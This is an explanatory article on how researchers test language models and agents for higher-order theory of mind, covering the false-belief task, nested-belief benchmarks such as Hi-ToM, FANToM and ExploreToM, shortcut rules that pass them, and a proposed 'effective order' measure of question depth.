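# Testing whether language-model agents track what other agents know: benchmarks for higher-order theory of mind

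## What does it mean for an agent to track what others know?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, knowledge and intentions, to others, and to use them to explain, predict or respond to what those others do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who worked with chimpanzees. They wrote in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* that an individual has a theory of mind "if he imputes mental states to himself ...". They called it a theory because nobody can see a belief, so one has to infer it, and the inference helps predict behaviour.

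An agent tracks what others know by keeping track of each one's epistemic state, meaning what that agent knows, believes and does not know at a given moment. People usually do this without noticing. Someone who phones home to say that the train is late is guessing that the people at home don't know yet. Higher-order theory of mind nests one such guess inside another, as in what A thinks B knows. Researchers now test for both abilities in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and in agents built on those models. An agent that shares a job with others has to track what they know, or it may repeat what they have already heard and leave out facts they need.

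### The false-belief task

Much of the testing is based on one short story. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it? The right answer is the basket. Four-year-olds tend to get this right and younger children tend to get it wrong (Bloom and German, 2000, *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*).

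In a 1978 comment on Premack and Woodruff's paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, explained why the test needs Sally to have a false belief. If Anne had left the chocolate in the basket, a child who answered "the basket" might be thinking about Sally's mind, or might just know where the chocolate is and expect a hungry person to go there. The experimenter couldn't tell which. Once Anne moves the chocolate to the box, a child who goes by where it actually is will answer "the box", and only Sally's outdated belief gives the child a reason to answer "the basket".

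Dennett took the idea from a puppet show. In the notes to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving with Dennett as guest, the hosts say he also drew a second lesson from the show, which psychologists ignored. He thought the test should look for spontaneous behaviour, such as laughing at the right moment, rather than rely on verbal questions, because nobody could interpret the results of those. Nearly fifty years later, much of the argument about language models is over the same choice between asking questions and observing behaviour.

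In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children can track what someone else knows. In their story, a boy named Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The Sally-Anne version followed in 1985 and simplified the task so that children with autism could take it.

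A child may fail the false-belief task for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. As Bloom and German point out, the child also has to follow two characters through a story, remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves no beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows.

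A correct answer also doesn't prove that a child is tracking what someone else knows. Medical Xpress (2021) reported on a research team that added a third hiding place to Maxi's kitchen. Children then guessed at chance between the two empty ones. The team attributes this to a cruder rule used by four- and five-year-olds: people who cannot see a thing do not know about it, and people who do not know always do the wrong thing. This rule gives the correct answer with two cupboards, where there is only one wrong place to look, but it doesn't determine which of the two wrong places to pick when there are three.

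### Beliefs about beliefs

In a variant of the story, Sally peeks through the window and sees Anne move the chocolate, but Anne doesn't notice. Sally knows that the chocolate is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Anne has a second-order belief, which is a belief about somebody's belief. She still expects Sally to look in the basket, but this answer is harder to reach than before, because a solver who goes by where the chocolate is or by what Sally really believes will say the box. Perner and Wimmer studied how children aged five to ten attribute second-order beliefs in a 1985 paper whose title begins "John thinks that Mary thinks that...".

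Beliefs about other people's mental states can be nested repeatedly. Premack and Woodruff (1978) gave the example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", but set such cases aside. They were not impressed by how well people handle this nesting, and wrote that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

Some coordination requires common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The economist Robert Aumann formalized the idea mathematically in 1976. The easiest way to create common knowledge is in public. If Sally and Anne stand together and watch the chocolate go into the box, each sees the other watching, and its location immediately becomes common knowledge. Private messages that can get lost don't have this effect. Suppose Anne sends Sally a note saying where the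 chocolate is. Sally reads it, but Anne can't be sure Sally knows until Sally replies. The reply might also get lost, so Sally can't be sure Anne received it until Anne acknowledges it. Each note that arrives adds one layer of knowledge, so no finite number of notes can create common knowledge.

### How agents come to know different things

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent, in the definition van Duijn and colleagues use, performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls, stores information between steps and repeats the process until the task is done.

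The harness largely determines what an agent can know about its situation. Beyond what the model learned in training, the agent has only the text the harness gives it, usually its instructions, its own observations so far and the messages it has received. Two agents running on the same model can therefore know different things, for example if only one of them was in the kitchen to see what happened there.

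Test designers deliberately give agents different knowledge. For example, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), places two or more agents in a simulated household where they move objects around and open or close furniture. Each agent gets private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs on, and has rooms it may not enter and a limit on how many messages it can send. In 172 of the 300 tasks, messages can pass only between certain pairs of agents. A few tasks add remote controls, where an agent flips something in one room and changes something in another, out of its sight.

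Because messages are capped, an agent that can send only one has to work out who lacks what information. Without the cap, every agent could tell everyone everything it saw, and none would need any idea of what the others were missing.

### One bowl, three layers

Logicians write "B knows X" as $K_B(X)$, where $K$ stands for "knows" and the subscript names the agent who knows. Juneja and colleagues count an agent as knowing a fact once it has observed the fact directly or received it in a message.

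Their running example involves a bowl and three agents, A, B and C. To fill in some details, suppose that A carries the bowl into the kitchen and puts it on the table, and that B and C are not allowed in the kitchen. Let X be "the bowl is on the table".

The first layer is just $X$. A has made it true, and nobody else's mind comes into it.

The second layer is $K_B(X)$, which means that B knows the bowl is on the table. Putting the bowl down did not make this true, because B did not see it happen. A has to realise that B doesn't know, and then tell B.

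The third layer is $K_C(K_B(X))$, which means C knows that B knows X. If A tells C "the bowl is on the table", C learns where the bowl is but not whether B has heard. To know that, C must hear from B, or hear from A that B got the message. If A can reach only B, and each agent can send only one message, then A must tell B where the bowl is and B must tell C.

The kitchen looks the same at all three layers, so a test that checks only where objects end up can miss whether the agents know what they are supposed to know.

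In standard epistemic logic an agent can know only what is true, so $K$ cannot describe Sally's false belief, which needs a separate belief operator. In practice, tracking knowledge and tracking belief overlap. If A later moves the bowl to a shelf and tells nobody, then B, like Sally, has a false belief about where an object is.

### Counting orders

From here on, the order of a thought is the number of nested mental states it attributes to others. The thinker's own mental state does not count, so "B thinks X" is first order and "B thinks C thinks X" is second order.

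Papers count orders differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Juneja and colleagues grade their tasks by K-depth, the number of nested $K$ operators in the formally stated goal, including the one for the outermost agent's own knowledge. A depth of *d* therefore corresponds to order *d* − 1. (Their text gives this conversion, but a table in the same paper labels the depths themselves as orders.) Orders in MoToMQA, a test of written stories with questions about nested beliefs, are also one higher because the respondent counts as a level. The table in this section takes C's point of view and adds a fourth agent, D, for the last row.

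| What C knows | Formula | Order | K-depth (EnactToM) | Order as MoToMQA counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl is on the table | $K_C(X)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B knows that the bowl is on the table | $K_C(K_B(X))$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B knows that A knows that the bowl is on the table | $K_C(K_B(K_A(X)))$ | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B knows that A knows that D knows that the bowl is on the table | $K_C(K_B(K_A(K_D(X))))$ | 3 | 4 | 4 |

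The conversion from K-depth holds for the outermost agent, here C. A, who put the bowl down, has to get C to know that B knows. A must therefore keep in mind a state of C's that is itself about a state of B's. This is second order because it involves two nested states of other agents. The agent that holds the information can thus need a higher order of theory of mind than the formula's depth suggests.

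### Literal, applied and functional theory of mind

Researchers can test for theory of mind in an agent's answers or in its actions, and they have separate names for the two.

Literal theory of mind means answering correctly when asked what another agent believes or will do. One way to test for it is with a belief question, which asks directly what an agent believes or knows, such as "Where does Sally think the chocolate is?"

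Applied theory of mind is using an attributed belief to answer a further question, without acting oneself. For example, to answer "Will Sally be surprised when she opens the basket?", the solver has to work out what Sally believes and then use that belief to predict her reaction.

Functional theory of mind means choosing one's actions well given what other agents know, believe or do. Someone who wants Sally to find her chocolate will tell her that Anne moved it if they know she missed the switch, but doesn't need to if they saw her peeking through the window. In the household, A shows functional theory of mind by using its only message to tell B about the bowl.

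Two-year-olds fit their requests to what a parent knows, even though they are too young to pass the Sally-Anne task. Bloom and German describe a study in which children of this age watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, sometimes with a parent present. When the children later asked for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had not seen where it went.

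The terms "literal" and "functional" in this sense come from *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), which formally defines literal theory of mind by the error in an agent's predictions and functional theory of mind by the reward the agent's actions lose. Both terms describe only performance, so an agent that adapts well to its partners has functional theory of mind on this account even if nothing inside it resembles an explicit model of their minds.

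Papers disagree about how to classify predictions of what somebody else will do. Riemer and colleagues call such a prediction "literal", since the agent making it has not yet done anything. SimpleToM, a benchmark of short synthetic stories, separates "explicit" questions about mental states from "applied" ones, and counts predictions of behaviour as applied. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) borrows the words "literal" and "functional" from Riemer and colleagues but defines them differently. Its "functional" task gives a model a profile of a speaker's beliefs, desires, emotions and so on, and asks which of four continuations of a conversation fits the profile. The model neither sees the conversation nor takes part in it.

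Under the definitions above, that is applied theory of mind. A prediction counts as literal when a test asks for it on its own, and as applied when the test checks whether a model can work out the behaviour that follows from a given or inferred belief. This distinction affects how to interpret a headline result. Yadav and colleagues credit Google's Gemini 3 Pro with robust functional theory of mind because it picked the continuations well, but their test did not measure whether it would choose its own words well with one of those speakers.

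## How do written belief questions work, and can they be passed by shortcuts?

The simplest way to test a language model for theory of mind is to give it a story like Sally and Anne's and ask a question about what a character believes. A short program can write thousands of these stories and work out the right answers by recording who was in the room at each step. But the stories are much the same apart from the names, so a model may learn the pattern instead of keeping track of what anybody believes.

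### How the tests are made and scored

Matthew Le and colleagues released a test called ToMi in 2019 after finding exploitable patterns in earlier tests, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). A ToMi story has about nine lines, two or three characters and two containers. Some questions ask where an object is now or where it was at the beginning, and the rest ask about first-order and second-order beliefs.

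*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended this format to fourth-order beliefs. It has 120 stories with five questions each, or 600 in all. Every story has five characters and one to three chapters. In each chapter, the characters enter a room. Each in turn then moves an object to another container or leaves it where it is, and goes out. In half of the stories, characters also lie to each other, publicly or privately, about where the object is. The five questions run from order zero ("Where is the carrot really?") to order four, with 15 containers to choose from, so a model that guesses will be right about 6.7% of the time. He and colleagues report plain accuracy and a stricter score, joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also got every lower-order question about that story right.

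Stories can also give the answer away, because the writer has to choose what to include and may add a line like "Carlos did not see this". *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses conversations instead, 256 of them, which a language model wrote and human workers checked. People chat about a topic such as pets, and some of them leave and come back. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever.

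Kim and colleagues then ask six types of question about this fact. Two are about what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, one with a free answer and one with a choice of two answers. Two call for lists, one of everybody who could say what breed Linda's dog is and one of everybody who knows that it is a golden retriever. The last two cover the same points as the lists, but with yes-or-no questions about each person in turn. The right answers to all six depend on who was there when Linda spoke. The wrong answers to the belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so a model that only matches words will tend to answer incorrectly.

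*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) went back to handwritten stories. Its benchmark, MoToMQA, has seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half of the statements are about nested mental states. The other half, matched in length, are about facts in the story, to check reading and memory. Street and colleagues also gave the test to 29,259 adults in the UK, each of whom read one story and judged one statement.

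MoToMQA labels its levels 2 to 6, which would be first to fifth order on the count used here if the labels counted only nested mental-state verbs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also count verbs that are side by side. The top two levels therefore reach only third or fourth order.

### A fourth-order question, worked through

The following paraphrase of a Hi-ToM story omits the irrelevant lines that the program mixes in, such as Noah seeing a monkey or Charlotte disliking a tomato.

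William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah are in a hall with a carrot in a red basket. William, Jack and Charlotte leave in that order without touching the carrot. Noah moves it to a green envelope and leaves. Hannah moves it back to the red basket and leaves. They all meet again in a waiting room. Charlotte announces to everyone that the carrot is in the green envelope, and then Hannah tells Charlotte privately that it is in a blue container. Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?

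Each story comes with a list of assumptions. Characters see everything that happens until they leave the room. They tend to lie, and telling a lie doesn't change what the liar believes. Listeners tend to trust a speaker who left the room after they did. Everyone knows the order in which people left and hears public announcements, but only the person addressed hears a private remark.

William last saw the carrot in the red basket, but Charlotte left after him, so he believes her announcement that it is in the green envelope. Hannah heard the announcement and knows that William left before Charlotte, so she thinks he believes it. Jack can work this out about Hannah, and Charlotte can work it out about Jack, so the answer is the green envelope.

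Hannah's private remark changes what Charlotte believes, because Hannah left after her, but it doesn't change what anyone thinks William believes. A model that answers "blue container" has reported Charlotte's own belief, and one that answers "red basket" may have reported the carrot's real location. But a model that ignores Charlotte, Jack and Hannah and tracks only William's belief will also give the correct answer, "green envelope", so it is unclear how many of the four layers this question tests.

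### What the models scored

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a preprint titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He had tried written versions of two tasks for children. One was the Sally-Anne task with a cat in place of the chocolate. In the other, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". Kosinski concluded that models at the time did about as well on such tasks as nine-year-olds, according to Ullman (2023) in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When Kosinski tested GPT-4, it solved tasks like the popcorn one 90% of the time, according to Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*.

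On MoToMQA, GPT-4 got 89% of the mental-state statements right, compared with 90% for the adults and 84% for Google's Flan-PaLM. Three other models scored between 50% and 59%, where 50% is chance. One of them scored 50% by answering "true" to every statement.

Street and colleagues also report that GPT-4 scored higher than the adults at the deepest level, 93% to 82%. This result is weak because the difference is not statistically significant and each level has only 14 statements, which the models answered under four conditions. One level down, the adults scored higher, 98% to 82%, and that difference is significant. The human scores come from majority votes, in which a statement counts as right if more than half of the people who saw it judged it correctly. A typical person would probably do worse, so the human benchmark is, if anything, too high.

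Hi-ToM was much harder for the models of that time. In June 2023 GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions correctly, or 60% when asked to write out its reasoning (chain of thought). The other three models He and colleagues tested did worse. Joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. GPT-4 seems to have simplified the questions, because 60% of its fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer for the same story, while the correct answers to the two questions match in only 22% of cases.

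Newer models do much better on Hi-ToM, which even the best earlier systems failed. With chain of thought, GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.8% in tests by You and colleagues (2026). Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62.5%.

The best of these scores are closer to the maximum achievable score than they look. Hi-ToM contains each question twice, in two prompt styles, and You et al. found that 138 of the 600 questions have different answers marked as correct in the two copies. The conflicts start at second order and affect 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A model that gives the same answer both times must get at least one copy of each conflicting question wrong, so it can't score above 88.5% across both copies.

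### Has the model seen the question before?

A model can also pass a test because its training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. The data may contain the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that removing exact copies doesn't solve this, since a paraphrase keeps the structure of the problem. Contamination is especially bad for the Sally-Anne story, because psychologists have been retelling it for forty years. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says GPT-4's training data probably included the theory-of-mind tasks that researchers later tested it on.

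Street and colleagues wrote new stories for this reason, and they share them only on request. GPT-4's 89% on MoToMQA is therefore hard to attribute to memory of that particular test. The 80% on Hi-ToM could more easily reflect memory, because its stories and answers have been online since 2023.

### Changing one detail

Another way to check for memorised patterns is to change a familiar story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Ullman did this to both of Kosinski's stories, again with GPT-3.5. When he made Sam's bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that she believed it was full of chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read the label, 97% when a friend had told her the bag held popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87% even when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself.

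In the cat story, John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box before leaving too. When Ullman asked where *Mark* thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability. This is perhaps the most revealing failure, because Mark moved the cat himself and the question is no harder than the one about John. A model would give the same answer if it had learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people look in the wrong place.

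The failures depended on the wording. With the transparent bag, the model favoured popcorn (58% to 36%) when the sentence to complete was "She loves eating". An earlier version of the paper reported a failure on this wording too, and Ullman attributes the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt.

Ullman uses an analogy to argue that a few odd failures can outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, but completely fails at 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average these results and say that the machine is 99% of the way to multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, because a real method for multiplying would work on both.

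Natalie Shapira and colleagues tried the alterations more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it. Pi and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right 18.8% of the time on versions of the label task with a transparent container. The task has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The models scored far lower because they repeatedly chose the answer on the label.

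Pi and colleagues wanted to know which step the models get wrong. Perhaps the models can reason about beliefs but miss an ordinary fact, such as that people can see through transparent things. The researchers took 14 of these stories, added one hint at a time, and ran each version 20 times per model.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
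| ...and anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| ...and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| ...and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| ...and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining what "transparent" means didn't help GPT-4 at all, but stating that she recognises the contents did. The last two rows are controls, and they suggest that the gain did not come just from a longer story or from any mention of a mental state. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 goes beyond pattern matching but often misses the common-sense step from looking at a thing to recognising it.

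This is a good reply to the claim that the models were only matching patterns, but a weaker defence of their theory of mind. The successful hint tells the model what the woman knows, whereas the original task was to work that out from what she could see. That inference is arguably a large part of theory of mind rather than separate common sense.

Some of the altered stories are also ambiguous. In Ullman's version of the cat story with see-through containers, John comes back into the room, where he could see the cat, but the story still ends by saying he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could take this as a hint that he hasn't noticed the cat. The story in which Sam filled the bag herself doesn't have this ambiguity.

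These figures are all for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show how a 2026 model would handle the same stories. Ullman anticipated this problem, writing that by the time someone shows that one system fails, a new one is out and someone claims that it succeeds.

### Asking about the same fact in several ways

FANToM checks for shortcuts by comparing a model's answers to different questions. Someone who has worked out that Kailey missed the remark about the dog's breed should be able to say what she believes and list who knows the breed. In 2023 the models were much better at choosing between two beliefs than at making the lists, even though choosing the right belief requires knowing who heard the remark. Kim and colleagues call this "illusory" theory of mind.

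Scores drop steeply when a model has to get every linked question right. GPT-4 with chain of thought did so for 26.6% of the question sets in June 2023 and, using the same version of the model, for only 14.8% in October. Humans scored 87.5%.

A score like this falls quickly even for a fairly good model. If a model gets each of five questions right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 33% of the time. The comparison with people also isn't quite fair, because the graduate students who took the test answered only three of the six types of question and worked through only 32 sets. Still, the questions all depend on the same fact, so a model that had worked out who knew it shouldn't make independent errors. GPT-4's low score suggests it handled each question separately.

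### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

A fixed set of stories gets easier as models improve. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that searches for new stories that a particular model will get wrong.

First, a language model generates characters, places and objects that go together. The program then builds plots from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody about it. A character may also watch in secret, or be distracted and miss what happens. After each action, the program updates its record of what each character believes, and it takes the questions and answers from this record.

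To decide which unfinished plot to extend next, the program uses a standard search method called A*, which gives each plot $s$ a cost:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of questions about the plot so far that the model answers correctly, and $h(s)$ is high if the plot is unlikely to end up the way the designer wants, for example with a certain number of people. The program extends the plots with the lowest total first, so it keeps adding to plots the model is already getting wrong.

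On the hardest kinds of story, GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B got none, even though these were first-order questions. These were the worst results among 18 combinations of permitted actions, and on the easiest combination GPT-4o reached 77%. The results show that a program can find stories that a model fails on, but they don't measure how well the model would do on ordinary stories, because the program selects stories that the model gets wrong.

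Such a search could also collect questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them would be marked as failures, but this doesn't seem to have happened. A program written by You and colleagues worked out the answers to 3,905 questions about locations in the published ExploreToM sample, and it agreed with the answer key on 98.5%. A more serious doubt is what the failures mean, because Sclar and colleagues found that models also struggle to keep track of plain facts, such as where an object is. A model that loses track of the apple can't work out where Anne thinks it is, however well it reasons about her beliefs.

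### Rules that never look at beliefs

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, examined whether a solver that ignores beliefs could pass these tests. They gave a language model a sample of questions and answers from each test and asked it to suggest simple rules for answering them. They then turned each rule into a few lines of code and tried it on other questions from the same test. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. Four of the eight tests had shortcuts.

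| Test | Rule | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Say where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room | 95% (99% at third and fourth order) |
| ExploreToM | Name the only room in the story, or the last container; for questions about the beginning, name the first container | 91% |
| ToMi | Name the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 75% |
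| FANToM | Say that a person knows if their name appears in the relevant part of the conversation; on factual questions, reject any answer with the words "does not provide" | 86% of those the rules cover |

The Hi-ToM result is awkward because the benchmark was designed with shortcuts in mind. Hi-ToM includes lies partly so that the answer would not simply be the object's first or last location, and it spreads the right answers fairly evenly through the stories. The rule does sometimes fail. On the carrot question it gives the red basket, because the carrot was there when Charlotte left the hall, but the right answer is the green envelope. Without Charlotte's announcement, the rule would have been correct.

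The ToMi rules are less damaging than they look. A solver doesn't need to consider anyone's beliefs to answer where an apple "really" is, because the question is only about the apple's location. An average over all the questions is therefore a poor measure of theory of mind, and researchers should report results on the belief questions separately.

The existence of these rules also doesn't show that models use them. On the tests with shortcuts, the rules scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have been applying them consistently. A solver that tracks no beliefs *could* get a high score on a test with a shortcut, but finding out whether a model has learned the shortcut requires looking at how it behaves elsewhere.

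### Training on the tests

The clearest evidence that models learn shortcuts comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned two small versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, on ExploreToM stories and then tested them on Hi-ToM, another set of belief questions. The smaller model rose from 49.5% to more than 93% on ExploreToM but fell from 38.5% to below 33% on Hi-ToM. The larger one rose above 94% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to about 35% on Hi-ToM.

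This happened whether Zhong and colleagues trained the models on the correct answers alone or used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers it produces itself. The models' written reasoning also got worse. In one example, the question was where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The model worked out what Jack had seen and gave that as its answer without considering Emma or Nathan.

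FANToM gives a milder version of the same result. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Flan-T5 XL, on some of the conversations and tested it on others about different topics. The model did about as well as people on individual question types, but it got all the linked questions right only 53.7% of the time, twice GPT-4's score but still far below the human score.

More encouragingly, Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ExploreToM stories, and its accuracy on ToMi rose by 27 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen result, because the second tests were very different. ToMi's stories are short and stop at second-order beliefs, while Hi-ToM's are longer and go up to fourth order. Sclar and colleagues also describe their own stories as covering everything in earlier tests like ToMi. Improvement on a test so similar to the training data is weak evidence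 that a model has learned to track beliefs in general.

The choice of training data also matters. Zhong and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on OpenToM, a set of stories in which they had found no shortcuts, and rewarded it for correct answers after it wrote out its reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 89% on OpenToM, but only from 67.5% to 70.4% on a separate test that uses conversations. When they trained the model on the answers alone, its score on the conversations fell to 56.8%. So training can produce some skill that carries over, but most of the gain was limited to the kind of story the model was trained on.

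### People take shortcuts too

Holding models to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair. Young children may pass the false-belief task with a cruder rule, as the experiment with three hiding places suggested, and adults also take shortcuts on deeply nested questions. According to You and colleagues, the psychologist Ross Wilson and colleagues showed in 2023 that people can solve some of these questions by following only part of the chain, and that their scores drop sharply when the questions can't be solved this way.

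Kosinski presented this kind of problem as a dilemma. Either the standard tests measure theory of mind and models that pass them have it, or the models don't have it and psychologists need to rethink tests they have relied on for decades. Ullman rejects this choice. He thinks it is reasonable to accept a test for people and still be suspicious of a machine that passes it, because we should also consider how each is likely to have reached the answer. Unlike a four-year-old, a language model has been trained on a large part of the internet.

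Some evidence suggests that people do more than follow patterns in language. In 2026, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models on stories that imply what a character knows without stating it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that the larger models responded more to these hints, but that the statistics of language did not fully explain how the hints affected people.

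## Does a question with four nested beliefs need four levels of reasoning?

A question with four nested beliefs usually doesn't need four levels of reasoning. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan are standing together in a kitchen when somebody puts a cake in the oven, and nobody moves it afterwards. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? The question names four layers of belief, but all four people saw the same thing and saw each other seeing it, so the answer is the oven. You et al. use a similar example to argue that the number of layers in a question is a poor measure of its difficulty. The difficulty depends on how many different points of view a solver has to keep apart.

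### Counting events instead of layers

You and colleagues propose a count based on the story, which they call effective order. They first turn the story into a list of *perspective records*, one for each event that affects what people believe about, say, where the cake is. They write the record of event $t$ as

$$E_t = V_t[\pi_t; \Delta_t](m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the location people saw or heard about, which may be wrong if somebody lied. $\Delta_t$ lists the people whose own belief changed to $m_t$. $\pi_t$ describes who had access to the information and who knew about whose access. If Amy and Ben watch the cake together, they form one group, {Amy, Ben}, and the event is common knowledge between them. If Amy secretly watches Ben, the record has {Amy} → {Ben}, because Amy knows what Ben saw but Ben doesn't know she saw anything.

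They then cut the question into *belief prefixes*, questions that start with the outermost person and add one person at a time. The prefixes of the kitchen question are "Where does Amy think the cake is?", "Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?" and so on up to the full question. For each prefix, they look for the latest record that settles it. A record settles a question about Amy's own belief if her name is in $\Delta_t$. It settles a longer prefix if the first person named is in the outermost group and each later person is in the same group as the one before, or in the next group along the arrow.

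If $s_j$ is the latest record that settles prefix $j$, the effective order of a question with $k$ layers is

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

This is the number of distinct events in the list. A question has *full effective order* when $r = k$, which means each layer depends on a different event.

Suppose Amy and Ben put a cake on the table together (event 1). Ben moves it to the oven while Amy secretly watches (event 2). Ben leaves, and Amy, now alone, moves the cake to the cupboard (event 3).

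| Question | Asked after | Event that settles the outer belief | Event that settles the full question | $r$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? | event 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | oven |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? | event 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | oven |
| Where does Ben think Amy thinks the cake is? | event 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | table |

Before Amy moves the cake, a solver can answer correctly by ignoring both people and reporting where the cake is. After she moves it to the cupboard, the correct answer stays the same, even though Amy knows the cake's new location. Swapping the names in the question changes the answer to the table, because that is the last place where Ben knows Amy saw the cake.

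The Hi-ToM carrot question in the previous section has four nested beliefs, but its effective order is at most three. Charlotte's public announcement determines both what she thinks Jack thinks and the answer to the full question.

### How deep the existing questions go

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three benchmarks. They built the records from the logs of the programs that generate the stories, so the calculation doesn't rely on the published answers.

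| Benchmark | Questions | Layers | Average effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on four separate events, while 89 depend on one or two. All three of the deepest questions are in stories where characters make claims to each other, so the lies that He and colleagues added made the test slightly deeper. ExploreToM's low figure weakens Sclar and colleagues' argument less, because the most striking failures they reported were on first-order questions, which can't be reduced any further.

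Layers collapse for three reasons. In Hi-ToM, 54% of the lost layers collapse because the person they add shared the event that already settles the next layer out, as with the four friends in the kitchen. Another 33% collapse because of "idle gaps", where one person leaves before another but nobody moves the object in between, so the difference in when they left doesn't matter. In the remaining 13%, a single claim or statement settles several layers at once. Idle gaps are the main cause in the other two benchmarks, and account for 2,881 of the 3,080 collapsed questions in ExploreToM.

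Even when the layers of belief rest on different events, a question can have the same answer as an easier one. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to the same question with one or more people dropped from the end of the chain. He and colleagues give a much lower figure, 22%, but they compare the answers only with what the innermost person believes.

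A separate problem is that some of the published answers may be wrong. Besides Hi-ToM's conflicting answers, You and colleagues found doubtful labels in ToMi. A program that applies their rules agreed with the published answer on all 550 second-order questions that ToMi labels as needing theory of mind, but on only 68% of the other 1,448. They take the disagreement as a sign of errors in ToMi's labels, which other researchers had reported in 2021.

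MoToMQA's handwritten stories have no action logs, so You and colleagues had a language model mark the event behind each layer, which makes this part of the audit less certain. They found no statement with an effective order above three. Some stories also state the nested belief outright. This weakens the finding that GPT-4 matched adults at the deepest levels, since neither GPT-4 nor the adults necessarily had to reason that deeply.

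### People stop partway too

Psychologists had already run into this problem. Earlier studies seemed to show that most adults can follow four or five nested mental states and some can follow eight. This was surprising because people rarely go beyond one or two levels in comparable tasks, such as guessing what a rival in a game expects them to do.

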